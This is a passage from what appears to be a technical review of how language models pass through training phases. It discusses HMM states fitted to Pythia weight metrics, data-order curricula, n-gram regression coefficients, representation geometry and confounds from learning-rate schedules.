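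Van der Wal and colleagues describe an initial learning phase between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then a "critical" phase up to step 100,000 in which most improvement happens. Their other results only partly fit this description. They trained classifiers to recover linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' representations. Scores on most of these tasks had stabilized by about step 10,000, before the critical phase. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark accuracy fell in all but the largest model.

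### Unstable runs

The two exceptions were the 410-million-parameter models trained with seeds 3 and 4. Their training losses spiked, and their final accuracy was unusually far from that of the other seeds. On the training maps, both runs entered state 2 early and jumped from there straight to state 4. They then fell back to an earlier state as their accuracy dropped sharply. The variance of the weights' singular values rose when the runs jumped and fell sharply when they went back. *PolyPythias* reports that these runs left the normal route on the maps long before their accuracy became abnormal.

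The HMM used only the weights, yet it singled out the same two runs that stood out in loss and accuracy. This is the best evidence in the study that the states reflect something important about the network. All ten seeds had the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule can't explain why those two differed from the rest.

The evidence that the maps can predict final accuracy is weaker. Like Hu and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the time each run spent in each state, but they used it to predict final accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter models, $R^2$ was 0.99. But one seed scored about 2.8 standard deviations below the average, and a regression that only separated this seed from the other nine would have an $R^2$ of about 0.9. At the four smaller sizes, $R^2$ averaged 0.46, while a regression on four random inputs would average about 0.44 with only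 ten runs.

They also assigned states to the largest models using HMMs fitted to smaller ones. This worked almost as well with the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models ($R^2$ of 0.96 or 0.97) but poorly with the smallest (0.18). A developer could therefore fit the HMM on models that take less compute to train, but would still have to complete most of the large model's training, because reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps.

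### Changing the order of the data

In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) asked whether the phases depend on the order of the training data. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained Pythia models on the same samples in four different orders. One order was random, and the other three each sorted the samples by one measure: the average age at which people learn the words in a sample, how common those words are, or how varied its verbs are.

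Elgaar and Amiri fitted one HMM to the 14-million-parameter runs in all four orders, using the 14 weight metrics. The runs passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in them. Sorting by word frequency lengthened the second phase, while the other two sorted orders lengthened the third. They conclude that changing the order doesn't create new phases.

Among models with 1 to 20 states, the five-state model scored best on both the BIC and a similar criterion, the AIC. Five is therefore a good number of states for describing these curves with this kind of model. This doesn't show that training has five phases, since the BIC is also best with five or six states for the steadily rising line in an earlier section.

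The choice of five states is also weak evidence that the phases are shared, because all the runs had to use one set of states and adding a state for only one order would incur a large penalty. If the fit used three seeds per order, 154 checkpoints per run and unrestricted covariance matrices, a sixth state would add 130 parameters and would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 490. If one order had its own phase lasting 20 checkpoints in each of its three runs, those 60 checkpoints would have to contribute about 8 each on average. A very distinctive phase could do this, but the HMM would probably merge a subtle one into a shared state. Fitting a separate HMM to each order and comparing the results would be a better test.

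Another of their results suggests that the shared map does miss something. They measured how concentrated the singular values of the output layer are, using

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log(r\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th of $r$ singular values in their sum. The result is 0 when all the values are equal and $\log r$ when only one is non-zero. (They call it singular entropy, although an ordinary entropy would move the other way.) In models with up to 160 million parameters, it rose sharply late in training under the random order, while the loss got worse. It stayed lower under the sorted orders. This is a substantial difference between the runs, but the five-state map has no separate state for it.

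The map also gives little information about particular skills. After training, the 14-million-parameter models were tested on phrases such as "at least" and "more than", where guessing would score 50%. The model trained in random order scored 61.9%, and the three trained on sorted data scored between 26.3% and 35.5%.

The experiment can't show why the time spent in each state changed. The Pile contains text from many sources, and sorting by a linguistic score also sorts by source. Ordering by word frequency, for example, puts more of the computer code early in training and more of the ordinary web text late. A longer phase could therefore reflect the type of text instead of its difficulty.

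### From word frequency to longer phrases

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, looked for phases in the probabilities that models give to words. They compared these with *n*-gram probabilities, which come from counting word sequences in the training text. A unigram probability is a word's overall frequency, while a 5-gram probability is how often the word follows the previous four words. After "a peanut butter and", "the" has a higher unigram probability than "jelly", but "jelly" has a higher 5-gram probability.

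For about 78,000 words in sentences that were absent from the models' training data, they fitted the regression

$$\log p_{\text{model}}=\beta_1\log p_{\text{unigram}}+\beta_5\log p_{\text{5-gram}}+\beta_s s+\text{constant},$$

where $s$ measures how similar the word's meaning is to its context. They put all the variables on the same scale and repeated the regression at each checkpoint. The coefficients went through three phases:

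| Phase | Unigram coefficient | 5-gram coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply | stays near zero or slightly below |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply |
| 3 | changes more slowly | changes more slowly |

At the end of phase 1, the three inputs explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell, but not below half. It fell most in the largest models, which had presumably learned patterns that the regression doesn't include.

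The pattern held across more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on two datasets. Michaelov and colleagues also trained 18 small models: six transformers, six RWKV models and six Mamba models. RWKV is a recurrent network that processes text one token at a time, and both it and Mamba carry a running summary of the text forward. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the predictions of any two of these models was at least 0.93.

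The coefficients are closer to progress measures than to task-agnostic ones, because choosing them required suspecting that models learn n-grams, and calculating them requires counts from the training text. They are therefore useful as an independent check on measures computed from weights or representations. However, the paper shows the phases as curves without giving exact steps for their boundaries, and the third phase begins with a gradual slowdown that would be hard to date precisely.

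### The geometry of representations

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked two measures of a model's internal representations. RankMe is the entropy version of PCA effective dimension from an earlier section. The other, $\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}$, describes how quickly the variances shrink from the strongest direction to the weakest:

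$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

The tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if $\alpha=1$, and a hundredth if $\alpha=2$. A higher $\alpha$ therefore usually goes with a lower RankMe.

They ran 15,000 sequences of web text through published checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, another openly released family, and used the last layer's values at the last token. The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but RankMe went down, up and down again:

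| Phase | RankMe | Change in the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | falls quickly | repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | grows two- to threefold | closer match to word sequences in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | falls | better answers to factual questions |

To measure how closely each model matched its training data, they compared its predictions with counts of what followed the longest run of immediately preceding text that also occurs in that data. In the Pythia models, agreement peaked near the end of the second phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about that time, and most of its improvement came in the third phase. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both the second and third phases.

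A toy model suggests why the dimension might rise and then fall. Li and colleagues analysed a linear network that predicts a class from a small number of internal values. When some classes were much more common than others and there were more classes than internal values, the network passed through similar phases. It separated the common classes first, and later had to fit the rare ones into directions it was already using. The final compression disappeared when they made the classes equally common or gave the network at least as many internal values as classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of internal values. The toy model has no attention layers and treats its examples as independent, so it shows only that these conditions can produce such phases.

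RankMe also gives most weight to directions that a model may hardly need. Removing the ten strongest directions from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model changed its SciQ accuracy from 83.8% to 84.9%, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%, about chance level. A change in RankMe could therefore come from directions that contribute little to SciQ accuracy.

They then followed an eight-billion-parameter model through post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The boundaries between its stages are known exactly because the developers change the training objective at each one. RankMe rose while the model learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A change in the curve's direction would therefore mark only the second boundary. During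 reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to solve a mathematics problem within 16 attempts but less likely within 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied.

### Whether the phases line up

The phases in word predictions are fairly consistent with the phases in representations. Michaelov and colleagues found that models first match word frequencies and then sequences of up to five words. Li and colleagues found that models match similarly short sequences most closely near the end of the phase in which their representations expand. But the two studies measured the match in different ways and on different text, and Li and colleagues describe their own findings as mainly correlational.

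The HMM states don't appear to line up with either. In most Pythia models, word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning explain at least half of the variance in word predictions after step 32, and in the smallest model they do so after step 128. So the first behavioural phase starts while the weights are still in the HMM's first state, which lasts for thousands of steps. The HMM also has four boundaries, compared with two for the word predictions. At every model size, the last two HMM boundaries come after step 58,000 on average, and neither of the other two studies reports a corresponding change in what the models had learned. Arnold and colleagues' output distances for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model don't match the HMM boundaries either, since their only lasting peak after the start of training was a small one around step 80,000.

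The weight-based states can still be right despite this mismatch, since weights can change in ways that hardly affect predictions. But a boundary between states shouldn't be treated as the point when the model learned something. Michaelov and colleagues used the PolyPythias models, so a direct comparison is possible. Fitting an HMM to their three coefficients at the same checkpoints could show whether seeds whose behaviour changes early also have early weight changes.

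### Learning-rate schedules

Language-model training usually starts with warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and then lowers the rate for the rest of the run. Both changes can produce phase boundaries. In the Pythia runs, warm-up ends at around step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the representations of linguistic information moved between consecutive checkpoints. This movement also peaked at around step 2,000 and then declined until the end, and they note that it roughly followed the learning rate. The first phase that Li and colleagues describe also coincides with warm-up. In all ten runs with 160 million parameters, the first HMM boundary falls at the same point, step 2,000, as one would expect if the learning-rate schedule caused it.

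The later decay can change the weights even if the network learns nothing new. In the AdamW update from an earlier section, each step adds a change of size $\eta\lVert u\rVert$ and shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta\gamma$. If the changes point in random directions, growth and shrinkage balance when

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{\eta\,\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ to a tenth would then eventually reduce the L2 norm by a factor of about 3.2. Real updates aren't random, and the run may end before the weights reach this balance, but the norm will still tend to fall.

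Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve and falls fastest about halfway through training, near step 72,000. The third HMM boundary comes between steps 58,000 and 73,000 on average, depending on the model's size. In the stable 410-million-parameter runs, the main changes at this boundary were decreases in the L2 norm, the variance of the weights and the median bias. A falling learning rate would explain the first two decreases, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the two unstable runs had the same schedule and never made this transition.

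The schedule also weakens the comparison of data orders. Elgaar and Amiri kept the learning rate and other settings the same for all four orders, so the schedule could be one reason the runs went through the same sequence of states.

The evidence from word predictions is less vulnerable to this problem, because the models differed in architecture, batch size and training length. The geometric phases are an intermediate case. They appeared in Pythia, whose learning rate follows a cosine curve, and in OLMo-2, whose rate falls linearly, so the exact shape of the decay probably doesn't cause them. The toy model also produced its phases with a fixed learning rate. But Pythia and OLMo-2 both used warm-up, which could explain the initial collapse.

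The most direct way to test whether a phase boundary comes from the learning-rate schedule is to change the schedule. If doubling the warm-up moves the boundary from step 2,000 to about step 4,000, the schedule is probably the cause. If the boundary stays where it was, the network's own learning is a better explanation.

### Sparse checkpoints and few seeds

Pythia's published checkpoints double in spacing up to step 512 and are 1,000 steps apart from step 1,000 onwards. Several circuits form between steps 1,000 and 5,000, a period with only five checkpoints, so transitions a few hundred steps apart would be indistinguishable. The spacing can also create an apparent transition. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the movement between consecutive checkpoints increased up to about step 1,000 and then levelled off, which could partly be because the gaps between checkpoints also stop growing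 at step 1,000.

Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were unstable, and a study with only a few seeds could easily have missed them. Two out of ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Most of the larger models in these studies have only one published run, so the evidence that phases recur across seeds comes mainly from models with fewer than 500 million parameters.
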